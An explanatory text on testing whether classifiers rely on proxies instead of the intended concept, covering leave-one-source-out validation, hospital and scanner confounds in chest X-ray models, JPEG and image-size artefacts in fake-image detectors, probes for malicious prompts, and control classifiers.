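Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the examples together, splits them into, say, five parts, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Every source then appears in both the training and test data, so a trace of the source that helps the classifier in training also helps it in the test. Leave-one-source-out testing uses a test source that was excluded from training, so traces found only in the training sources don't help.

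Each round trains a new classifier, so the method tests a training procedure rather than one finished classifier. To test a classifier that is already trained, the evaluator can use only sources that were not in its training data.

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested how well leaving out whole sources predicts performance at a new hospital. They treated each of five sources of heart recordings in turn as the new hospital and estimated the score there from the other four. For one of their networks, ordinary cross-validation overestimated the average AUROC across diagnoses by 0.112, while leaving out sources underestimated it by 0.006. But the errors from leaving out sources varied more between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.137 against 0.113, so a single estimate could still be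 far off. The method can also be pessimistic with only two or three sources, because each round then trains on much less varied data than the final classifier will have.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data. The Indiana X-rays included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), but the whole interval lies below 0.931.

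The higher score is suspicious even without the Indiana result. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The mixture was easier than either part because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Zech and colleagues therefore tried a model that ignored the image and ranked each case by its hospital's pneumonia rate, and it had an AUROC of 0.861.

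That figure is easy to check. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other cases from the NIH. The AUROC of a score that takes only two values is the average of these two shares, or 0.86.

A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Like a partial-input baseline, such a classifier shows only that a proxy is available. To test whether the pneumonia network used it, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The hospital-only column below is calculated from the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

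| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only rule | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where it was trained. Unequal rates raised its score at those hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. The Indiana intervals are wide, so the differences within the last column are uncertain, but the gap between the last two columns is clear in every row with unequal rates.

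### What counts as one source

A hospital may be too large a unit to hold out. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and the two departments had different pneumonia rates. The departments had used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers realised only after inspecting the images by hand. Leaving out Indiana would not show whether a classifier built for Mount Sinai alone relied on the scanner, so the evaluator would have to leave out a department instead. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers of encrypted network traffic, where the result of a grouped split depends on what defines the groups.

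Datasets with different names can share a source. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020), a review of COVID-19 imaging studies, warns of "Frankenstein datasets", which are assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) explains that two of these may contain the same third dataset, so a researcher who trains on one and tests on the other may be testing on training examples. The evaluator should trace each dataset back to whoever first collected it and merge those with a common origin. Leinonen and colleagues merged three pairs of heart-recording databases for this reason.

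Copies can remain after datasets are merged. *Analysis of Chest X-ray for COVID-19 Diagnosis* reports that some images in a private collection were also in a public one, because a participating hospital had contributed to both. A search for copies can start with identifiers, but these may need converting to a standard format first. In *BigBIO* (2022), a collection of biomedical text datasets, article numbers had to be converted before the articles shared between datasets could be counted. Matching identifiers do not prove that two items are copies. Leinonen and colleagues found 144 recordings whose metadata matched another recording's, but only 132 of them contained identical data.

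The evaluator can find near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that items with similar content have similar lists, and inspecting the closest pairs by hand. If one copy is in the held-out source, the evaluator has to remove the other from the training data.

When a collection has many sources that are too small to test one by one, they can be held out in groups. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) divided tumour slides from many hospitals into three groups without splitting any hospital, using an optimisation method to make the class balance of the groups as equal as possible. In ordinary cross-validation, networks had appeared to predict 56 properties of the patients and tumours from the slides. With whole hospitals held out, the AUROC fell for 51 of these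 properties, and 20 were no longer detectable.

### Sources with only one class

If every example from a source has the same label, anything that identifies the source also gives the label. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular fake-news dataset in which all the real articles came from one news agency and all the fake ones from other outlets. A classifier given only the subject field, and none of the text, had a perfect F1 score.

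Verma then removed the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicate articles. The duplicates had put copies of 19% of the test articles in the training data. The F1 score of a simple text classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the publishers' styles still differed. On a separately built dataset of political claims, three models had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57.

Leave-one-source-out testing requires both classes to remain in the training data whichever source is left out. The original dataset doesn't meet this requirement, because all its real articles came from the news agency. The COVID-19 X-ray datasets mentioned earlier also had one source per class, which *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) calls near worst-case confounding.

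One-class sources also complicate scoring, because they have no AUROC of their own. The evaluator can report the classifier's accuracy on each source at a fixed threshold, or pool the scores from all rounds and calculate one AUROC.

Pooling scores across rounds can introduce a bias. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) demonstrates this for single held-out examples. Leaving out a positive example makes the remaining training data slightly more negative, so the classifier gives that example a lower score. On random data, where the AUROC should have been 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Leaving out a whole source that contains only one class changes the balance far more. The remedy is to drop training examples of the class opposite to the held-out data until every round has the same balance.

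### Eighteen datasets of prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the method to probes that detect malicious prompts, which include requests for harmful content, attempts to bypass a language model's safety training, and instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two datasets shared a system prompt and an objective, so Fomin merged them for the main test, leaving 17 sources. Six were entirely malicious, five entirely harmless and six mixed.

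The main probe was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models.

| Model | Cross-validation | Whole datasets left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
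| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUROCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) The four score almost equally in cross-validation, so those scores gave no sign that the probes on the two Qwen models would do much worse on unfamiliar datasets. The true gaps may be slightly larger, because Fomin used scores on the left-out datasets to choose which layer to read in the three added models.

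A close equivalent of Zech and colleagues' trivial model here would be a rule that ranks each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset. From the sizes and shares that Fomin reports, this rule's AUROC would be about 0.97, well above what the real probe achieved on unfamiliar datasets. Llama's activations also contained enough information to identify the source of most prompts. A source-identity classifier was right for 96.6% of prompts using features derived from the activations, and for 89.1% using the raw activations that the main probe used. Always naming the largest dataset would be right for about 14%.

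One-class datasets explain only part of the drop in accuracy. On five of the mixed datasets, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when Fomin left the dataset out. Knowing which of these datasets a prompt came from isn't enough to determine its label, so the probe must also have learned something narrower, such as how one dataset's malicious prompts differ from its harmless ones.

This check excluded the sixth mixed dataset, which is 95% malicious. Fomin gives a gap of 41.1 points with it included, but accuracy on that dataset alone would have to fall by about 90 points to produce that gap. Its accuracy in the main results is 63.1%, so the check probably used a different version of the probe. The main results still show a gap in the same direction, averaging about 15 points, weighted by size, across the four mixed datasets with official test sets.

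Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove the copies in the others, so some of the scores on harmless prompts are probably too high. Related datasets have a similar effect. The probe caught 71.1% of the requests in two collections of plainly harmful requests when Fomin left out one collection at a time, but only 44.6% when Fomin left out both together.

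### Which features depend on one dataset

Fomin also looked for the features responsible, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and which are often easier to interpret. Let wⱼ be the weight that a probe trained on all the datasets gives to feature j, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ the weight after retraining without dataset i. The coefficient retention of the feature is

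rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without dataset A and 0.1 without dataset B, its retention is 0.05, because nearly all of its weight depended on B. A negative retention means that the weight changed sign. Fomin treats a retention below 0.5 as a sign of a proxy. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights counted as proxies on Llama, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 would give 7 features and 0.7 would give 28.

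Six of the 14 were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look useful. One of these kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing.

A feature can have low retention without being a proxy. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is removed. Retention is also a poor measure of how much the whole probe depends on a feature. Deleting all 14 features changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 features caused the gap.

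### Standard remedies did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways of making the probe rely less on the dataset. The four that changed how much each dataset, attack category or class counted in training did not help. Adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the dataset, gained 0.4 points but gave unstable results. Deleting the 22 suspect features on Gemma gained 0.7 points.

The most informative attempt removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered the overall result by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The effect on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4. Some of the removed directions evidently also helped to detect attacks, as expected in a benchmark where 11 of the 17 sources have only one class. Much of what separates those sources also separates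 malicious prompts from harmless ones. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better settings might work better.

### Compared with constructed cells

Leaving out sources can expose a proxy that nobody has thought of, whereas a suite of constructed cells tests only the proxies that its designer named. Few evaluators would have listed Mount Sinai's scanners as a possible proxy.

But a low score on a left-out source doesn't identify the proxy, or even show that there is one. The examples may be harder, or the labels may follow another standard. Mount Sinai's labels, for instance, counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. An in-distribution score for the same source helps to separate these explanations. On one of Fomin's mixed datasets, the probe's accuracy was 77.7% with the dataset left out of training and only 80.2% with it included. On another,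 leaving the dataset out lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 69.1%, so difficulty alone can't explain the low score.

The method also misses any proxy that all the sources share, such as the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Some sources are much better than others at revealing a proxy. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared question-answering datasets and found that TriviaQA was the best at exposing reliance on proxies but among the worst to train on. Models trained on it relied on proxies almost five times as much as models trained on some other datasets. A dataset's reputation for producing robust models is therefore no reason to choose it as the test. The evaluator should report the result for each left-out source separately.

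When a classifier does badly on a held-out source, constructed test cases can help find the cause. After their COVID-19 classifiers did badly on X-rays from other sources, DeGrave and colleagues mapped which parts of each image had influenced the prediction. The maps often highlighted the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these markers between positive and negative images. This moved the predictions towards the class that each marker usually accompanied, and it moved them further than swapping random patches of the same size did.

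## Test sets that carry the training artefact

A test set can't expose a proxy if it preserves the proxy's correlation with the label. This limit applies to a held-out source that shares the proxy with the training sources, and to every other kind of shift. A classifier that relies on the proxy can therefore pass a test that looks hard because it differs from the training data in many other ways.

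Two earlier tests had this fault. The blurred stars and moons stayed in their original corners, and the square wave had the same variance as the old sine wave.

An artefact-only rule classifies inputs by the artefact alone, so its accuracy depends only on how often the artefact gives the right label in the test set. Adding more generators or hospitals makes no difference if their data all contain the same artefact. Evaluators can easily overlook a shared artefact because artefacts often come from steps that seem too routine to matter, such as saving the files.

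### JPEG photographs and PNG generated images

*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem in fake-image detection back to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that a dataset of tampered and untouched photographs used different levels of JPEG compression for the two classes. JPEG compression shrinks files by discarding fine detail, which PNG compression does not do. The loss leaves faint traces in the picture, which are stronger at lower quality settings.

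GenImage, a dataset from 2023, contains over a million photographs and about as many images from eight AI generators. Its standard test looks demanding because researchers train a detector on one generator's images and test it on images from the others. A detector that passes seems to have learned something that generated images have in common.

However, *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reported that GenImage's photographs were JPEGs, most of them at quality 96, while the images from all eight generators were PNGs. Switching generators therefore did not remove the artefact. Five other datasets had similar differences. The table shows how a rule that labels images with JPEG traces as real and all others as generated would score on four possible test sets, each with equal numbers of real and generated images.

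| Test set | Accuracy of the JPEG rule |
|---|---|
| GenImage as published, any generator | 100% |
| All images compressed as JPEGs | 50% |
| No images compressed | 50% |
| Uncompressed photographs, generated images as JPEGs | 0% |

Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on the published data, then compressed the test images at quality 95, a change that people can hardly see. Average accuracy across the generators was 53.9%. The detectors mostly called generated images real, and the one trained on BigGAN's output did so for every compressed one.

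A JPEG rule would produce this pattern of errors, but so could a detector that relied on the faint traces a generator leaves, because compression may erase those traces.

### The control with real photographs

To separate the two explanations, Grommelt and colleagues compressed real photographs, which contain no generator traces to erase. They started with uncompressed pictures of faces and used a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney.

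| Compression | None | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs correctly called real | 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 100% |

The detector misclassified almost a fifth of the real photographs as generated, and light compression corrected most of these errors. This is strong evidence that it used JPEG traces as a sign that an image was real.

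Another possible explanation is that some photographs may contain fine detail that resembles a generator's traces, which compression would erase too. A later experiment makes this unlikely. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) trained three detectors on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images, changing only the compression of each class. The detectors gave scores from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). The table shows how far JPEG compression moved the scores, averaged over several quality levels.

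| Training data | Shift for photographs | Shift for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes randomly compressed | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only photographs compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

Compressing a photograph made the second detector more likely to call it real and the third more likely to call it generated. The difference in training can explain both results, which are hard to explain by the loss of misleading detail.

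The usual robustness test, which compresses both test classes equally, gave similar results for the second and third detectors, although they had learned opposite rules. An evaluator should therefore also compress one class at a time and check which way the scores move. The scores of the two classes should move towards each other if compression only erases useful traces, and in the same direction if the detector uses compression as a sign of one class.

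Ricker and colleagues summarise this by adding the two average shifts, so that equal and opposite movements cancel. The sum can be misleading when a detector's scores aren't symmetrical to begin with. Suppose photographs average 0.1 and generated images 0.6, and heavy compression moves both to 0.5. The shifts are +0.4 and −0.1, so the sum is 0.3, even though the detector has only lost the ability to tell the two apart.

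They also tested six published detectors and found that none was completely unbiased across compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to grey. For one of them, AIDE, compression pushed the scores towards "real" but raised both accuracy and AUROC on the main test data. An evaluator who looked only at these metrics would have thought compression was harmless.

### Image size

GenImage's second artefact was image size. Each generator produced square images of a single size, between 128 and 1,024 pixels across depending on the generator, while the photographs varied in size and were mostly around 450 pixels. The detectors resized every image to 224 pixels, and resizing can leave traces that depend on how much the size changes.

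Grommelt and colleagues could not see this size effect in the original detectors, because the photographs' JPEG traces let those detectors classify photographs of every size almost perfectly. It appeared once they retrained the detectors with both classes at JPEG quality 96. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images then classified most photographs correctly, but did worse on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

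To correct both artefacts, the researchers trained detectors on photographs with sides of 450 to 550 pixels and generated images of 512 pixels, all compressed at quality 96. They also matched the number of images for each type of object. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across the generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another type of network. The comparison is partly indirect because they also compressed the PNG test images for the corrected detectors, which had not been trained on uncompressed images.

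The gain was not uniform, and detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on Wukong, whose images are the same size. The original test had made them look better at recognising a new generator than they were.

The original detectors averaged about 72%, so they did not follow a pure JPEG rule, which would have scored 100%. Correcting the compression alone improved accuracy on other generators only slightly. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned to distinguish real JPEG traces from the imitations that some generators produce after training on JPEGs. These imitations could differ between generators. A poor score on a test that carries an artefact therefore does not prove that the classifier ignores the artefact.

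### Which results survive correction

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) re-examines GenImage with two detectors that need no training on labelled real and generated images. One passes an image through part of Stable Diffusion and measures how closely the output matches the original; the match should be closer for generated images. The other adds noise to the image and measures how much a vision model's representation of it changes. Zhou and Wang tested both detectors on 800 photographs and 700 generated images, first in their published form and then with all of them re-encoded as JPEGs at quality 95.

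| Detector and test | AUROC as published | AUROC after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, version A | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| Version A, then JPEG quality 50 | 0.762 | 0.760 |
| Reconstruction, version B | 0.825 | 0.835 |
| Noise | 0.692 | 0.682 |
| Noise, Stable Diffusion 1.5 only | 0.408 | 0.400 |

Versions A and B use different networks to compare the image with its reconstruction. The correction hardly changed their overall scores or the broad pattern of which generators were easy or hard to detect. The noise detector still ranked Stable Diffusion images the wrong way round.

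The correction changed the conclusion about robustness. In the published data, version A seemed to improve by 0.022 under heavy compression. The correction halved this gain, and most of what remained came from BigGAN.

The other scores were stable, but trained detectors' scores might not be. The detectors tested here had not been fitted to GenImage, so they had no chance to learn its file formats. Re-encoding also left a difference between the photographs and the generated images, because it compressed the photographs a second time and the generated images only once.

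The correction did not deal with image size either. Version B had an AUROC of 0.911 on BigGAN when Zhou and Wang enlarged its small images to 512 pixels, but only 0.528 when they kept the original size. The detector may have been responding partly to the enlargement, although it also had far fewer pixels at the original size.

Guillaro and colleagues tested 15 earlier detectors on part of GenImage after compressing the generated images to about the same quality as the photographs. The detectors' balanced accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 79.0%. Many had been trained on older generators, so the low scores have more than one possible cause. Some detectors' uneven results across test sets are more suspicious. NPR, for example, scored 50.7% on this set and 49.9% on images from social media, but 87.0% on another benchmark. Guillaro and colleagues suggest that such detectors may be exploiting biases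 in particular datasets.

### COVID-19 radiographs from new hospitals

In the second case, DeGrave and colleagues trained COVID-19 classifiers on data in which each class had its own source. The 408 positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and over 100,000 negative ones came from the NIH. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

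The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network wasn't the cause. The Spanish positives were identified by laboratory tests, so some of those patients might have had no visible signs of disease. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The remaining half of the performance may not reflect real skill at recognising the disease, because the Spanish test set also took its positives and negatives from separate collections. Some differences between these collections resembled those in the training data. For example, patients' positions in the image differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the projection (whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or the reverse)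 in the new hospitals as well as in the old ones.

Such a proxy could account for much of a classifier's test score. If, say, 80% of the positives and 30% of the negatives had a front-to-back projection, a rule based on projection alone would have an AUROC of 0.75, the average of its 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity. An evaluator can calculate the rule's actual AUROC from patient records before testing a classifier.

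DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This follows if the proxies contributed anything to the half of that performance that survived, but the experiments don't show how much the proxies contributed.

### Swapped markers and moved shoulders

In one pair of X-rays, the marker swap mentioned earlier raised the negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. It lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

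DeGrave and colleagues compared this with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their reported p-values imply that none of these patches lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. Most random patches contain ordinary tissue, while a marker is a bright symbol, so pasting in a bright symbol that neither dataset used would have been a closer control.

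The same method worked for positioning. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones, raised the log odds by 6.57. Again, only about four in 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

Marker styles don't reliably indicate COVID-19 in other hospitals, so testing on images from a new source can reveal a classifier's reliance on them. The difference in positioning was also present in the Spanish data, so relying on it could raise a classifier's score on that external test.

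Cropping the images doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) cropped X-rays to the lungs, which removed most of the markers. A network trained on German COVID-19 cases and US pneumonia cases had an AUROC of 1.00 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.38 on images from other sources. When the training images came from two Spanish collections, the AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.63.

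Each unfamiliar source in these tests also contained only one class. It was largely luck whether a source's peculiarities resembled those of the right class or the wrong class in training, so even the 0.63 may be partly due to the sources.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues then trained the first network further, on 80 COVID-19 X-rays from a Spanish collection and 80 pneumonia X-rays from CheXpert, a US collection. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the Spanish images and from 12% to 94% on the CheXpert images. But after the extra training, the previously external test shared the training artefact, because each disease came from a single collection. A network could therefore reach these accuracies by learning to tell the two collections apart. The researchers tried to identify the image regions that the network used, but the results were unclear, and they say that it may still have relied on proxies.

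### Tracing each class from collection to file

An evaluator can look for shared artefacts before testing any classifier, starting with a record of how each class in the training data and in each test set was collected and processed. The record should cover who or what the examples came from, the equipment, the dates, any selection, and every crop, resize and save. If the two classes' records differ in the same way in training and test, the suite may carry the training artefact.

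This record should also describe the people in the data. Ben Ahmed and colleagues found that several earlier studies had compared COVID-19 patients, whose average age was over 40, with pneumonia patients aged one to five. A classifier could have separated the two groups by rib cage size.

An image's file name doesn't reliably show how the image has been compressed. Ricker and colleagues had to exclude one generator's images because they were JPEGs resaved as PNGs. Two JPEGs can also have been compressed differently. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 generated faces, all JPEGs of the same dimensions. After a reviewer raised the question, they compared the files' quantisation tables, the lists of numbers that determine how much detail JPEG discards. All 250 photographs they checked had the same table,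 and all 250 generated faces they checked shared a different one, so a program could separate these images by class from the tables alone.

Singh and colleagues' best single detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on the faces but 0.456 (95% interval 0.331 to 0.586) on a second set of 80 screenshots. It may have failed because the screenshots showed unfamiliar kinds of image, or because they lacked the difference in compression between the two classes of faces. The researchers say they can't tell which without compressing both classes of faces identically and rerunning the test.

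### Running the finished suite without the concept

The next step is to fit an artefact-only rule to the training data and run it, unchanged, on every cell of the finished suite. For images, the rule might use file size, dimensions, compression settings and date. It should score at chance, except in cells that deliberately reverse the artefact, where it should score near zero. Fitting a new rule to the test data is also useful, but it can detect artefacts that the training data doesn't share.

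Some artefacts are visible only in the picture. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) built classifiers to detect two of these, sharpness and contrast. They took 46,894 X-rays without disease findings, split them at random into two classes, and altered the sharpness or contrast of one class. Because there was no disease to detect, the classifiers could learn only the alteration.

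Before using these classifiers, the researchers checked them on COVID-19 X-rays whose positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and period. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers added the artefact to one class, the classifiers separated the classes perfectly. The researchers then ran the classifiers on finished datasets.

| Dataset | Sharpness classifier (AUROC) | Contrast classifier (AUROC) |
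|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, a widely available public dataset | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV, Spain | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, several US institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

These classifiers had learned nothing about COVID-19 but did well on COVIDx. A network trained on COVIDx to detect the disease had an AUROC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. A network trained on the better-matched hospital data had a lower AUROC on its own test set, 0.78, but scored about the same on other datasets, from 0.75 to 0.79.

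The BIMCV result doesn't show that the Spanish test set used by DeGrave and colleagues is free of the artefact, because they combined BIMCV's positive X-rays with negatives from another collection, while Zhang and colleagues took both classes from BIMCV. The same positive images can reveal their label when paired with some negatives but not others, so an evaluator has to check each pairing.

A more general check is a partial-input baseline, which is a classifier trained and tested on inputs with the concept removed. For the stars and moons, the evaluator replaces each figure with a disc of the same area in the same place, trains a classifier on the altered training pictures, and tests it on the altered suite. This classifier can learn position and size but not shape. For chest X-rays, the evaluator can cover the lungs and leave the markers, shoulders and borders visible.

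Generator traces can be spread over the whole image, so covering part of it does not remove them. The evaluator can instead use only photographs and process half of them in the same way as the generated images. If a classifier can tell the processed photographs from the unprocessed ones, it is detecting the processing.

Chance performance never means exactly 0.5 in a finite test. For m positives and n negatives, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is approximately

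√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

With 100 examples of each class, the standard error is 0.041, so a check could score from about 0.42 to 0.58 by chance. With 1,000 of each, the range is about 0.475 to 0.525. A score well below the range is as much a warning as one well above it. When Zhang and colleagues compared real X-rays with artificial ones, their contrast classifier had an AUROC of 0.05, which is a nearly perfect separation.

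### Equalising the files

If a check finds an artefact, the evaluator can try to process both classes identically. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saved every image using the same JPEG process and quantisation tables. This removes any difference in the final file format, but it can't undo earlier compression.

Starting from uncompressed originals avoids that problem. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a detector that was retrained on PNG versions of both classes and did well on PNG test images and on JPEGs at two quality levels. Compressing one class at a time would have made this a stricter test. If no uncompressed photographs exist, the evaluator can select photographs with one known quality setting and compress the generated images once to match, as Grommelt and colleagues did for their training data.

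Randomly compressing training images is a weaker remedy. It makes the two classes overlap more, but Grommelt and colleagues point out that the photographs still go through one more round of compression than the generated images.

Equalising can also create a new artefact. Guillaro and colleagues describe a case in which researchers resized all the real images to a common resolution but not the generated ones, so traces of resizing identified the real images. They instead generate each fake from a real photograph, so that both have the same content. But even closely matched pairs may differ in unintended ways. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) cites evidence that matching images pixel by pixel does not fully match their frequencies (the balance of coarse and fine detail).

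The evaluator therefore has to repeat the checks after equalising. For example, to test whether a classifier can detect double compression, they can compress half of a set of uncompressed photographs once and the other half twice, then train a classifier to tell the halves apart. If it succeeds, and the classes in the suite differ in how many times their images were compressed, equalising has replaced one artefact with another.

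### What chance performance leaves open

A chance-level score may simply mean that the check was too weak to detect an artefact. Adding a known artefact to the suite, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows whether the check can detect that artefact at the strength tested. The check could still miss a fainter artefact or one of another kind.

Averaging over cells can hide an artefact too, since AUROCs of 0.9 in one cell and 0.1 in another average to 0.5.

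Removing the concept may also remove the artefact. For example, if a difference in contrast exists only in the lungs, covering them hides it, but a classifier given the whole X-ray could still use that difference.

Some proxies come from the patient sample rather than from file processing. If the positive patients are mostly men and the negative ones mostly women, a classifier can use sex as a proxy even when the scanners and file formats are identical. The evaluator has to balance the patients by sex or report the results separately for each sex.

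In other cases it isn't clear whether a feature is an artefact. Grommelt and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion and some other generators deliberately add a hidden fingerprint to their images. A detector could learn to rely on this fingerprint, and a check that uses only photographs wouldn't reveal that. The detector is right to use the fingerprint if the concept is "this image carries Stable Diffusion's mark", but if the concept is "a generator made this image", the suite also needs generated images without the fingerprint. These can come from a generator that doesn't add one or from a copy of a generator with fingerprinting turned off.

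## Checking the suite on classifiers whose rule is known

A suite that passes the artefact-only checks may still fail to separate the concept from the proxy. Its shifts may be too mild to affect a classifier that uses the proxy, or its cases may be so hard that every classifier does badly. Running the suite on classifiers whose rule is known, before running it on the classifier under test, can reveal either problem.

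### The two controls

The proxy control is a classifier that relies on the proxy, so it should fail wherever the proxy and the concept imply different labels. The concept control is trained on data in which the proxy was uninformative, and it should pass. The evaluator needs both because a flawed suite can still produce the expected result on one of them. The proxy control would also fail on illegible pictures, and the concept control would also pass a suite that repeated the training conditions.

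For the stars and moons, a hand-written position rule shows whether the cells reverse the proxy as planned, but a trained network may react to blur or unfamiliar sizes in ways the rule doesn't. The evaluator should therefore also train two controls of the same type as the classifier under test, on the same amount of data. The proxy control could train on pictures where the label depends on the corner and the shape is random, and the concept control on pictures where the label depends on the shape and the position and size are random.

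Training a classifier on data designed to teach a rule doesn't guarantee that it learns that rule, so the evaluator has to check what each control learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked networks trained with planted proxies, such as a hospital tag pasted onto every hand X-ray of one age group. They took untagged images that the network had assigned to other age groups, added the tag, and measured how often the network switched to the tagged group. They classed a network as relying on the proxy if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and every planted proxy.

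Such a check has to be separate from the suite, because the calibration would succeed automatically if an evaluator chose proxy controls from networks that had failed the suite.

Adebayo and colleagues used their controls to test explanation methods, some of which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. These methods could reveal a visible tag to someone who already suspected it, but they were less effective for a blurred background. Some also pointed to a proxy in normally trained networks, an error that could not have been found by testing only networks that used the proxy. A method's rates of false alarms and missed proxies can differ widely. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025), a detection method raised no false alarms on normally trained networks but found the planted proxy in only 79% of datasets.

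### Five sounds and their proxies

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained both kinds of control for five sounds. For example, one classifier learned applause from clips that also contained laughter, and another from clips without laughter. The clips for the other four classes were the same for both. The score averages the share of target clips recognised and the share of other clips correctly rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

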